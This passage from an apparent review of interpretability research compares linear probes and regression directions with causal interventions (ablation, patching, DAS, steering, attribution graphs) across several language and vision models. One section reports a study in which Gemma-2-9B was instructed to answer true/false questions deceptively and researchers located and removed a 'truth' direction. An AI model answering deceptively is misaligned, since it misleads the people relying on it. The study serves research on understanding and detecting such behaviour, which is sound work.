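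The researchers then tested the hypothesis by ablation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the logits made the network's errors significantly worse. Removing all the other frequencies reduced its loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70%. However, the only step after the logits is the conversion to probabilities, so this test amounts to arithmetic on recorded outputs. Replacing the 433 neurons with their formulas, a more demanding intervention, raised the loss by only 3%.

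Interventions therefore confirmed an account that Fourier analysis, regression and a reading of the weights had already made very plausible. The conditions were unusually favorable, since the researchers could record every possible input, the network had only one layer, and someone had thought to look for waves. Finding waves is also not enough to identify the algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts later findings that changing the training settings could produce qualitatively different mechanisms for the same task.

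Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues reinterpret the sudden jump. They measured how well earlier versions of the network did with only the five frequencies and without them. The clock mechanism had been forming since about pass 1,400, while accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. Accuracy jumped when training removed the memorised answers that were still interfering.

### From Dallas to Austin

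Language models in commercial use are far too large for this treatment, so circuit tracing works on a more readable substitute. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build it by training a *cross-layer transcoder* to reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs using features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder gives the *replacement model*. In an 18-layer test model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of prompts, excluding prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.

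That is too inaccurate to explain a particular answer. So for each prompt, the researchers add back the transcoder's errors and hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their values from the original run. This forces the outputs to match exactly, so the match is no evidence that the mechanisms are the same.

An *attribution graph* describes this corrected version on one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active features, the leftover errors and the possible outputs. The strength of an arrow from one node to another is the first node's activation times the weight between them, so a feature with activation 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5. The contributions arriving at a feature add up to its total input. Building the graph requires a recorded run and the weights but no interventions.

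Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, "Dallas" activates features for Texas, and "capital" activates features for saying a capital. Together these features promote "Austin". To test the middle step, the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento".

A probe would very likely also have found Texas, since any good representation of Dallas includes its state. But it would have found Texas just as easily in a model that had memorised the answer "Austin" and did not use the state. Replacing Texas with California in that model would not have changed the answer.

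Interventions can also show whether two steps run in sequence or in parallel. Ameisen and colleagues traced how the 18-layer model completes a sentence about the sport Michael Jordan plays. Suppressing either the "sport" features or the "Michael Jordan" features changed the answer a lot but affected the other group comparatively little. The two groups therefore contribute mostly in parallel, which decoding both concepts would not have revealed.

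The predictions are less accurate in detail. For 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku has one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. Suppressing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 in the units column and kept the tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but it gave 91.

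A major limitation of attribution graphs is that they hold attention patterns fixed, so they show what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In the indirect-object circuit, the decisive step is that one set of heads changes where another set attends, and an attribution graph leaves out this kind of step.

### Six months after August

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and converting 14 into February. The model represents the months as a circle, in calendar order, but it doesn't get the answer by turning halfway round the circle, as one might guess from how the small network did modular addition.

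A table of the model's errors supports the same conclusion. The model was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but its accuracy fell to 55% when the sum went past December. If the model were adding months on a circle, passing December would be no different from passing any other month.

To locate the steps, Feucht and colleagues wrote down a causal model with separate variables for the starting month, the number to add and the answer. They then used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which looks for a few directions in activation space that behave like one of these variables when researchers swap them between prompts. If the columns of R are those directions, the swap changes the original activation h_o to

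h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o),

where h_c comes from the other prompt. Swapping the starting month from "six months after October" into "two months after April", for example, should produce December. DAS adjusts R until such predictions come true as often as possible.

Just before the MLP in layer 18, the researchers could swap the starting point or the number to add with 93% to 99% success for months, weekdays and hours. Just after it, success at swapping the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and swapping the answer became possible. The model was evidently combining the two inputs in that MLP. Yet when the researchers used PCA and a probe at the same position, they could not reliably find a circle of answers until layers 22 to 25.

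The most direct evidence came from patching between tasks. Moving the answer's directions from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition prompt tended to produce 14 and never made a month more likely. Across month prompts, the model gave the expected sum more than 60% of the time, counting answers that were 100 too high. For prompts that the model had answered wrongly, such as "twenty months after October", patching recovered the correct sum in 63% of interventions, so the model had often added correctly and then failed to convert the sum into a month.

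Regression also worked here, once it had a better target. Feucht and colleagues fitted linear probes on plain addition to predict the sine and cosine of the sum at different periods. They found clear signals at periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers. They could then steer the answers about months, weekdays and hours along the same directions, although they had to make the signals ten times their normal size. They also identified 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in the layer, that do much of the adding. Setting these to zero cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%.

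The evidence for weekdays is weaker. Patched answers came out four too high, so the researchers renumbered Monday as 5, based on the results they were trying to explain. For steering, results were most consistent when they counted Saturday as 0, which makes Monday 2. They admit this is messy and do not claim to know how the model numbers the days.

### What the extra evidence costs

Probing every layer can misplace a step in a computation. In Llama, researchers who probed only for the circle would have placed the answer at least four layers too late. Probes also don't reveal the routes between components or the effect of changing a value to one that the model never produces by itself. The interventions supplied this information in all three language-model cases, and it was often specific enough to be proved wrong, as with the 91.

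Finding circuits this way takes a lot of work. Nanda and colleagues report significant manual effort for a single-layer network with one task. Anthropic estimated that a person needed a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words. Even after automatic pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, and people have to label the features and group them. Ameisen and colleagues tried to group features by clustering, but no automated method could produce all the groups they needed. Researchers also have to train the transcoder, though they can use the same one for many prompts. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) gave other researchers tools to make graphs for popular open models.

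These studies also cover a limited range of cases and components. Lindsey and colleagues' success rate of about a quarter applies only to the prompts they chose to try. Wang and colleagues explained the attention heads but not the MLPs, although GPT-2 Small could not do the task when they disabled all the MLPs after the first layer. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, the next size up, they found that some heads that directly affected the answer did not attend to either name. Feucht and colleagues studied one model and did not explain how it converts 14 to February. Each behaviour takes so much labour to study that it is understandable why some researchers would like to find circuits by regression instead.

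## Probes and interventions compared in the same model

Feucht and colleagues used probes and interventions on the same layers of Llama, and the probes placed the answer several layers too late. Other researchers have designed studies mainly to make this comparison, and their results range from almost complete disagreement between the two methods to agreement in every test.

### Two early tests

If a model uses a piece of information, deleting that information from its activations should make it perform worse. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues applied this idea to BERT, a Google language model that predicts a word from the text on both sides of it. They trained a linear probe to predict a grammatical property and removed the directions the probe relied on. They repeated both steps on what was left until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing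 the most common label, a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Then they had BERT predict the word from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

In the main version of the test BERT could see the word it had to produce, so it began with an accuracy of 94%.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | BERT's accuracy after removal | BERT's accuracy after random removal |
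|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76% | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 90% | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92% | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 94% | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 85% | 94% | 94% |
| End of a phrase | 83% | 94% | 94% |

Phrase boundaries were easy to decode, but removing them did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage caused by removing each property. However, six is a very small sample for a correlation, and the accuracies are not really comparable because always guessing the most common label gives 86% accuracy for named entities but only 11% for grammatical relations.

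The removal was also crude, because INLP deleted grammatical relations by taking out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, which would damage almost anything. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the test on three of the properties, and for two of them random removal did more damage than INLP. The paper also tested mean projection, which removes one direction per label. That direction is the difference between the label's average activation and the average of all the others. Deleting grammatical relations this way lowered BERT's accuracy from 94% to 79%, while random removal left it at 94%. BERT seems to use grammatical relations, but much less than the original fall to 7% suggested.

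Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, made a similar comparison in four image classifiers. They sorted the units in each layer into 16 equal-sized groups by how much more or less they responded to a class, such as bookcases, than to other classes, and by how active they were in general. They fitted a probe to each group, then ablated the group by setting its units to zero and counted how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking. Probes did well on units that responded either much more or much less to the class than to others. Ablation did the most damage when the units were both highly active in general and much more responsive to the class than to others. A unit that is less active for bookcases than for other classes is informative about bookcases, but setting a unit to zero changes very little when its activity is already low, which may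 explain much of the mismatch.

Whether a statistic predicts a unit's importance also depends on which outcome researchers measure. Earlier work had found that a unit's preference for one class poorly predicted its importance to overall accuracy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) found that units that preferred one class were still crucial for recognising that class.

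### How to turn a probe into an intervention

Suppose a probe computes the score s = w·h + b from an activation h, where w has length one, and a positive score indicates that the subject of a sentence is singular and a negative score that it is plural. Researchers can steer along w to raise or lower the score, or subtract sw to make it zero, which favors neither singular nor plural. A counterfactual edit subtracts 2sw, which changes a score of 3 to −3, so the probe classifies a singular subject as plural by the same margin. Practical methods often combine many directions, or use a nonlinear probe and follow its gradient.

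Any such edit may leave some of the property behind or damage other properties. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines *completeness* as how thoroughly an edit changes the target property, and *selectivity* as how little it changes anything else. The paper tests both on BERT with sentences like "The boy with the keys [blank] the door". The target property is the grammatical number of the subject ("boy"), and the other property is the grammatical number of the noun nearer the blank ("keys").

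To score an edit, they trained separate validation probes on other data, in which the two properties varied independently. Let P be the probabilities a validation probe gives after the edit and P* the intended ones. The completeness of a counterfactual edit is

C = 1 − δ(P, P*),

where δ is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. If the edit should make the subject plural and the validation probe gives plural a probability of 0.9, then C = 0.9. For removal the intended probabilities are equal, and the researchers rescale δ so that C still runs from 0 to 1. Selectivity S compares the probabilities for the other property before and after the edit in much the same way. Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two, 2CS / (C + S), which is low if either is low. The table shows each method at its most reliable strength in BERT's final layer.

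| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (linear, counterfactual) | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM (nonlinear, counterfactual) | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP (linear, removal) | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE (linear, removal) | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

With every method, an edit strong enough to change the target property completely eventually altered the other property too. AlterRep and INLP used the same probes, so AlterRep's advantage came entirely from how it applied them. BERT normally chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time, but after most AlterRep edits it nearly always chose the wrong one. The nonlinear edits were more reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was more reliable in layers 10 to 12.

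The low scores for removal may be partly unfair. Canby and colleagues point out that the subject of every English sentence has a grammatical number, so removal produces activations unlike any the validation probes were trained on.

These scores affect how to interpret the other studies. If an incomplete edit has no effect, the model may still be using what the edit left behind. A large effect from an unselective edit may be due to other things the edit changed.

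Researchers also have to measure how an intervention affects the model itself. In *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, Diera and Scherp (2026) altered sparse features linked to relations such as synonymy in Llama 3.1 8B, but they measured the change in a probe's score, so they do not claim that the features affect the words the model predicts.

### Counting objects and matching brackets

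A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes one token for each patch, plus a CLS token that the classifier uses to produce its answer. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles, from 1 to 10, until it made no errors. They then ran it on an image with two objects, A and B, and on a copy without B, and patched tokens from one run into the other.

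In the early layers, copying B's token into the image without B changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. In the middle layers, copying A's token did the same, even though A was in both images, and copying it in the opposite direction changed the answer from 2 to 1. A's token apparently contained information about the rest of the image, yet a linear probe recovered the count from such tokens only poorly. In the final layers, the probe's accuracy rose above 90%, but patching the object tokens no longer affected the answer. For the CLS token, probes passed 90% accuracy by the middle layers, while patching changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang found the same general pattern in 20 pairs of images.

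The model's architecture makes the result for the final layers less surprising. The classifier takes its answer from the CLS token, so whatever the object tokens contain after the last attention step cannot affect that answer. This is enough to rule those tokens out without an experiment.

In the middle layers, the two methods tested slightly different things. The probe was trained on about 750 images and had to give the exact count from one randomly chosen token. The patch replaced a token's whole activation and only had to push the answer from 1 to 2. In a test with three objects, patching the rectangle's token into an image that contained only the rectangle raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 3. This suggests that the token carries a crude signal about the count, which would be hard to decode but could still affect the output.

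*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) uses a task where the relevant information is known exactly. Two-layer transformers were trained on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]), in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. Linear probes recovered how deeply nested a position was and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting, but removing the corresponding directions had almost no effect on accuracy. Blocking attention from a closing bracket to the bracket it had to match lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking a randomly chosen connection lowered it by 1 point.

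The model may still have used depth and distance. Deleting a direction is very different from cutting a connection, and further tests by Sharma and colleagues indicated that this information helped determine where the model attended.

### A truth direction and its parts

A probe can find a direction that affects a model's answers and still mislead researchers about which parts of that direction have the effect. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied Google's open model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct as it answered "True" or "False" to factual statements after being instructed to answer deceptively. They used regression to find a truth direction w in layer 20. It separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one 98% of the time. Removing the whole direction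 changed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements, so the direction had a causal effect on its answers.

They then used an SAE to split the activations into 16,384 features. If feature i has direction dᵢ and activation fᵢ, the probe's score is approximately

w·h ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ(w·dᵢ).

Features can be ranked by the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely each one lines up with the probe. Removing the top 16 by this measure flipped 6.1% of answers. The researchers also fitted a set of weights to find the features that contributed most to the probe's score when their activations were taken into account. Removing the top 16 of these flipped 17.6%, nearly three times as many and almost as many as removing the whole direction. Removing 16 random features flipped 0.8%.

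The rankings differ because a feature's contribution to the score depends on both w·dᵢ and its activation. A feature with w·dᵢ = 0.9 and a typical activation of 0.1 adds 0.09 to the score, while one with w·dᵢ = 0.3 and an activation of 10 adds 3. Only three features were in the top 16 of both rankings. Similarly, Hayne and colleagues had found that the units that mattered most in their image classifiers were active as well as selective.

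Tiwari and colleagues conclude that interventions are needed to distinguish the features a model relies on from those a probe relies on. But the feature selection that worked best was itself statistical, because it used only the probe, the recorded activations and a fitting procedure. Intervention was needed only to find out which selection was right. Ranking features by the gradient of the model's output, which is closer to a causal method, flipped 5.4% of answers, no better than ranking them by alignment with the probe.

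The choice of probe also mattered. The researchers set aside a logistic regression because changing its penalty replaced most of its 30 most important features, even though its accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%. As in the two-unit network, several sets of weights fitted the data about equally well.

These results come from one layer of one model, which answered "True" to 710 of 800 test statements before any intervention. Removing 16 features that ranked highly for both the probe and the gradient changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features affected the model's tendency to answer "True", but removing them did not make it answer truthfully.

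### Readable from the start of training

*Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) compared probes with steering during the training of six sizes of Pythia, an open model series with versions saved throughout training. It covered eight points in training and four families of tasks. By step 1,000 of 143,000, probes could decode the target information in every size with an AUROC of at least 0.99. The models' outputs took much longer to reflect that information. In the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the output's AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over training.

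Compared with steering along random directions, steering along the probe's direction had no clear effect in 43 of the 48 combinations of model size and training step. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 steps, it made the correct answer less likely. It helped significantly only in the largest model at step 8,000, and that effect had disappeared by step 16,000.

Xun's subtitle describes representations that become readable before they become causal. The evidence that they become readable early is strong, but there is little evidence that they become causal later, since a causal effect almost never appeared. With 48 tests and a threshold of two standard deviations, chance alone would produce about two significant results.

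The experiment could also have missed real effects. The standard edit added a vector of length one at a single site, and its largest effect was 0.016 on the logit scale, which is smaller than the measurement noise for the two largest models. Stronger edits within the planned range did not help, but Feucht and colleagues had to multiply some of their signals by ten before steering worked. A replication on two sizes of OLMo-2, another open model, gave weaker results in the same direction.

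### Planning a rhyme

Circuit tracing had suggested that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans a couplet's rhyme at the line break, before writing the second line. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. For example, given "She felt a sudden sense of fright," a model might continue "and hoped that dawn would end the night."

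In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break predicted the upcoming rhyme word clearly better than a probe one token later. In Gemma-3, this advantage grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. On this evidence, all three families plan ahead once the models are large enough.

To test this, Ma and Rui patched in activations from a first line that ended in a different word, such as "fear", and counted how often the second line rhymed with the new word. The table shows the results of patching every layer at one position.

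| Model | New rhyme after patching the last word | New rhyme after patching the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. When the researchers patched one layer at a time, control shifted from the rhyme word at the end of the line to the line break at around layer 30. The other models continued to rely on the rhyme word. Their line breaks may have picked up information about the rhyme by attending to that word, without any later step using that information.

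Observation still helped find the route. Ma and Rui ranked Gemma's attention heads by how strongly they attended from the line break to the rhyme word, which requires only a recorded run. Patching any one head at the line break had no measurable effect. Path patching through the top five together produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, which was 90% of the effect of replacing everything at the line break in the best single layer. Random sets of heads had no effect.

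The patching used only five pairs of prompts, so the rates are imprecise. Steering with ten rhyme schemes gave the same contrast between the largest models of the three families.

### Tone of voice

Decoding and intervention agreed much better in speech models. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, studied four language models that accept audio. They used recordings with matched wording, so only the voice distinguished a question from a statement or a happy speaker from a sad one. They mainly used the logit lens, which applies a model's output weights to an intermediate activation as if it came from the last layer. This let them check whether, for example, "question" scored higher than "statement", and choose the layer where the lens worked best.

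At that layer, they added the difference of means between the two groups of recordings, which moved the answer in the predicted direction in all 18 combinations of model and contrast. They also patched in activations from recordings with the opposite tone. For one collection of emotional speech, they tested four models on two contrasts in both directions, and all 16 shifts were in the predicted direction. The effects were largest in the two models with the clearest internal signal for these recordings and smallest in Phi-4, which had the weakest signal.

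Part of the agreement probably comes from using the logit lens. It applies the weights that produce the output, so a direction it picks up in a late layer can probably raise the score of the corresponding answer. A probe trained on arbitrary labels has no such connection to the output.

The models also made less use of these signals than the interventions might suggest. DeSTA2.5-Audio answered "statement" to every recording in the question test, although its activations separated questions from statements perfectly. Increasing a small set of sparse features raised the share of questions it recognised from 3% to 100%. But strong edits also made the models misclassify some recordings of the opposite kind, so they biased the models towards an answer without restoring the ability to tell the two apart. Decoding identified a signal that could control the answer, but it did not show how much the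 model relied on that signal at its normal strength.

### When decoding has been a good guide

Decoding has been most informative close to the output, and when researchers account for how strongly each feature is normally active. It has been least informative about which token positions the model uses for its answer. Attention copies information widely, so researchers can often decode the same fact from many tokens when only a few of them affect the answer. The architecture prevents some of these copies from affecting it, such as those at the object tokens after the last attention step. It does not rule out the copies at line breaks in Qwen and Llama, because later tokens could attend to them.

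Even when a probe and an intervention agree, the probe may only narrow the search for where to intervene. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared the two methods in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. An unrestricted probe could distinguish two tasks at every layer because the tasks used different words, so it did not indicate where to intervene. A probe restricted to one axis was perfectly accurate at layer 5, where intervening along the same axis also had its largest effect, but this probe was informative from layer 0 to layer 15. In one part of another model, BAGEL, the decodable signal was confined to particular layers, but intervening along a single axis there had no effect.

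Probing every layer and position is therefore a way to choose where to intervene first that takes little compute. But weak decodability is a poor reason to skip a component, because that rule would have excluded the middle-layer tokens in the counting model.

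## Why some regression directions control a model and others do not

Tiwari and colleagues changed 18% of Gemma's answers by removing a truth direction they had found with regression, while Xun steered Pythia along probe directions with almost no effect. Such differences may come from the models and tasks, but they may also come from the regression itself. Many directions predict a concept almost equally well, and the way researchers fit a probe determines which one they get.

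### Weights that cancel noise

Neuroscientists ran into this problem when they trained classifiers on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, warn against taking a large weight on a channel, such as an electrode, as a sign that the channel carries the signal. In their simplest example, one channel records a signal s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and another records only the disturbance:

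x₁ = s + d, x₂ = d.

The best way to recover s is to compute x₁ − x₂. This gives both channels weights of the same size, although x₂ contains no signal. A surgeon who used such weights to decide where to cut could remove the wrong tissue.

Haufe and colleagues distinguish the weights w, which they call a *filter*, from the *activation pattern*, which gives the signal's strength in each channel. For a single linear probe, the pattern is proportional to Σw, the covariance of each channel with the probe's output, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the recordings. In the example, the filter is (1, −1) and, if s and d are independent, the pattern is (1, 0). A stronger signal would therefore raise only x₁, while steering along the filter would also lower x₂.

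In simulations with 64 channels and a known pattern, the weights of an unpenalised logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalising squared weights raised the correlation to 0.76, and converting the weights into patterns raised it to between 0.96 and 0.99.

Researchers can check a filter in a language model by pushing the model's activations along it, which they can't do with brain recordings. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) uses this test to study how the fitting procedure affects a probe's control over a model.

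### The weight on a quiet direction

They compared ordinary least squares (OLS), which minimises only the squared prediction error, with ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights. The researcher chooses λ.

To see what the penalty does, describe each activation by its coordinates along the principal components. These coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset, so the regression splits into a separate problem for each component. Let zⱼ be example j's coordinate along one component and fⱼ its target value, both with their averages subtracted. The weight w on that component minimises

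Σⱼ (w zⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives w(Σⱼ zⱼ² + λ) = Σⱼ zⱼfⱼ. Dividing by the number of examples n gives

w = cov / (variance + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between the component and the target in the sample, and variance is the sample variance along the component. OLS is the case λ = 0.

In a finite sample, even a component unrelated to the target will typically have a covariance with it of about σᵥσ_f/√n, where σᵥ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. OLS divides this by σᵥ², which gives a weight of about σ_f/(σᵥ√n), so the weight grows as σᵥ gets smaller. With ridge regression, the divisor can't fall below λ/n, so the weight shrinks towards zero as σᵥ approaches zero. The table gives typical weights for 8,000 examples and a target with a variance of 1.

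| Standard deviation along an unrelated component | OLS weight | Ridge weight, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.1 | 0.00009 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 0.005 |

For comparison, a component with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target gets a weight of 0.25 from OLS and 0.19 from ridge. OLS can therefore give a useless low-variance component more than four times the weight of a useful one.

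This does little harm to the predictions, because a weight of 1.1 on a coordinate of about 0.01 shifts the prediction by about 0.01. But steering changes each component in proportion to its weight, so a push along the probe's direction goes mostly into the useless component.

Small errors from thousands of useless components add up on new data, which is the usual reason for preferring ridge regression. More data would fix that problem, but it wouldn't help with low-variance components that really do covary slightly with the target but that the model doesn't use.

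The two-unit network from earlier is such a case. The best probe for the concept had weights (1, 0), although only h₂, a noisy copy of h₁, affected the output. Because the two units are nearly equal, their sum varies much more than their difference. The weights (1, 0) contain equal parts of both, and ridge shrinks the difference part far more. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01 and λ/n is 0.01, the weights become about (0.50, 0.495). A push along that direction also raises h₂, which changes the output. Ridge gives h₂ weight because it varies with h₁, not because ridge has detected that the output depends on h₂.

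When the penalty λ is very large, the divisor is nearly the same for every component, so the weights are nearly proportional to the covariances with the target. Haufe and colleagues show that these covariances are also the activation pattern of an OLS probe. Raising λ therefore gradually turns the direction from the OLS filter towards its pattern.

### A direction chosen by its effects

Emneby and colleagues needed a reference direction that did not depend on decodability, so they used DAS, which Feucht and colleagues also used to locate the steps of month arithmetic. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced DAS to find variables that a network spreads over several units.

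One of their examples is a tiny network that computes "p and q" from inputs of 0 or 1:

h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q, h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q,

with the answer "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Suppose researchers run it on p = 0, q = 1 and swap in values from a run on p = 1, q = 1. Swapping p should make the answer true. But swapping h₁ alone gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is too low, because each unit mixes p with q. If one rotates the axes by 20 degrees, a single direction carries p and nothing else. Swapping along that direction gives 1.88, and the answer becomes true.

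DAS finds such a rotation by gradient descent. Even when every swap has the predicted effect, the result can still be interpreted in more than one way. In a language task, Geiger and colleagues found what looked like a representation of whether one word entails another, but it was made up of two representations of the words' identities.

### A transformer that tracks beliefs

The first test used a transformer trained on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a random process that moves between hidden states and emits a visible symbol at each step. This one had three states and the symbols A, B and C. An ideal observer's belief is the probability it gives each state, which it updates by Bayes' rule after every symbol. Shai, Marzen and colleagues had trained the network and recovered these beliefs from its 64-dimensional residual stream by plain linear regression in *Transformers Represent Belief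 State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024). The fit held up when they used a fifth of the data to predict the rest, and it collapsed when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs. They did not intervene on the directions they found.

The process is fully known, so the correct prediction for any belief is also known. Emneby and colleagues ran the same network on every possible sequence of one to eight symbols, weighting each sequence by its probability. For each probe, they made the smallest change to the activations that would move the probe's output to a chosen belief. They then compared the network's predictions with the correct predictions for that belief. Both errors in the table are mean squared errors.

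| Method | Error in decoding beliefs | Error after intervention | Variance along the directions | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |

OLS decoded the beliefs about 40 times more accurately than ridge, but steering with it had virtually no effect on the network's predictions.

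Overfitting does not explain why OLS fails to control the model. When the researchers fitted the probes to part of the data and tested them on the rest, OLS had an error of 0.0004 and ridge 0.005, but OLS still did not control the model. Anyone who followed the standard practice of choosing the probe that predicts best on held-out data would have chosen OLS.

This network is an extreme case, though. A single component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ held 91.5% of the OLS probe's squared weight. Its standard deviation, about a billionth, could be little more than rounding error, and a researcher who noticed it would probably discard the component.

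### Birth years in Llama 2

The second test used birth years, which researchers already knew how to steer. *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) had applied partial least squares, a regression method that finds a few directions with high covariance with the target. In Llama 2 13B, seven directions accounted for 91% of the variance in the birth years the model gave for well-known people. Pushing along one of them changed the model's answer for the philosopher Karl Popper from 1902 to 1929, 1957 and eventually 2012. Since a working direction exists, a failure to steer birth years is probably the fault of the probe.

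Emneby and colleagues used the smaller Llama-2-7B and 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19", so that the next digit gives the decade. They fitted probes to each person's true birth year, using the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name. To test a direction, they replaced the component of a base person's activation along that direction with the same component from a source person's activation. For a base person born in the 1920s and a source person born in the 1980s, the model's average predicted digit should move from about 2 to about 8. The intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the new prediction and the source person's decade.

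| Method | Error in decoding birth year | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0.07 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

Without any intervention, the loss was 13.7. Ridge and DAS roughly halved it. The typical miss, which is the square root of the loss, fell from 3.7 decades to 2.7 with ridge and 2.5 with DAS. Even the DAS direction, which was trained for control, gave only partial control.

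The ridge direction was surprisingly close to the DAS direction, given that two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular. Ridge gave little weight to the component with the highest variance (25,570, about 6,700 times that of the ridge direction), so the closeness did not come from favoring whatever varies most.

The results also fit the account of where the OLS weight goes. For 3,976 of the 4,096 components, the covariance with birth year was within three standard errors of zero. Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search the 100 components with the largest OLS weights for a direction that changed the answer, in case the components worked in combination, but found none. However, these components held only about a third of the squared weight.

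OLS fails partly because of how the test is designed. A swap moves an activation only as far as two people normally differ along the direction, which for OLS is about one-thirteenth as far as for ridge. A much larger push might have had some effect, but it would have produced activations that never occur in normal use. The swaps show that Llama's answers do not depend on the natural variation along the OLS direction.

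Here, unlike in the toy network, testing on held-out data would have revealed a problem. With an 80/20 split, the OLS error rose from 0.05 on the training data to 0.38 on the held-out 20%, while the ridge error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28.

### Who chooses the penalty

As Emneby and colleagues increased λ in Llama, the ridge direction turned steadily towards the DAS direction and then away again. The decoding error on the full dataset rose throughout, so it didn't indicate which λ to choose. They chose the λ with the lowest intervention loss, and they had also picked layer 8 by its intervention effects. Regression produced a direction close to the causal one, but they needed interventions to pick it out from about a dozen candidates.

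Comparing a dozen finished directions should still take far fewer interventions than training one by gradient descent, and the regression was fitted without causal data. Regression is therefore a good way to generate candidates for a causal test.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, ran a similar sweep for yes-or-no concepts in three models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Their directions have the form

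w = (S + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀),

where μ₁ and μ₀ are the two groups' average activations, S is the covariance within the groups and I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives a direction tuned to separate the groups, and a very large one gives the plain difference of means. They compared directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction could win just by disrupting the model more.

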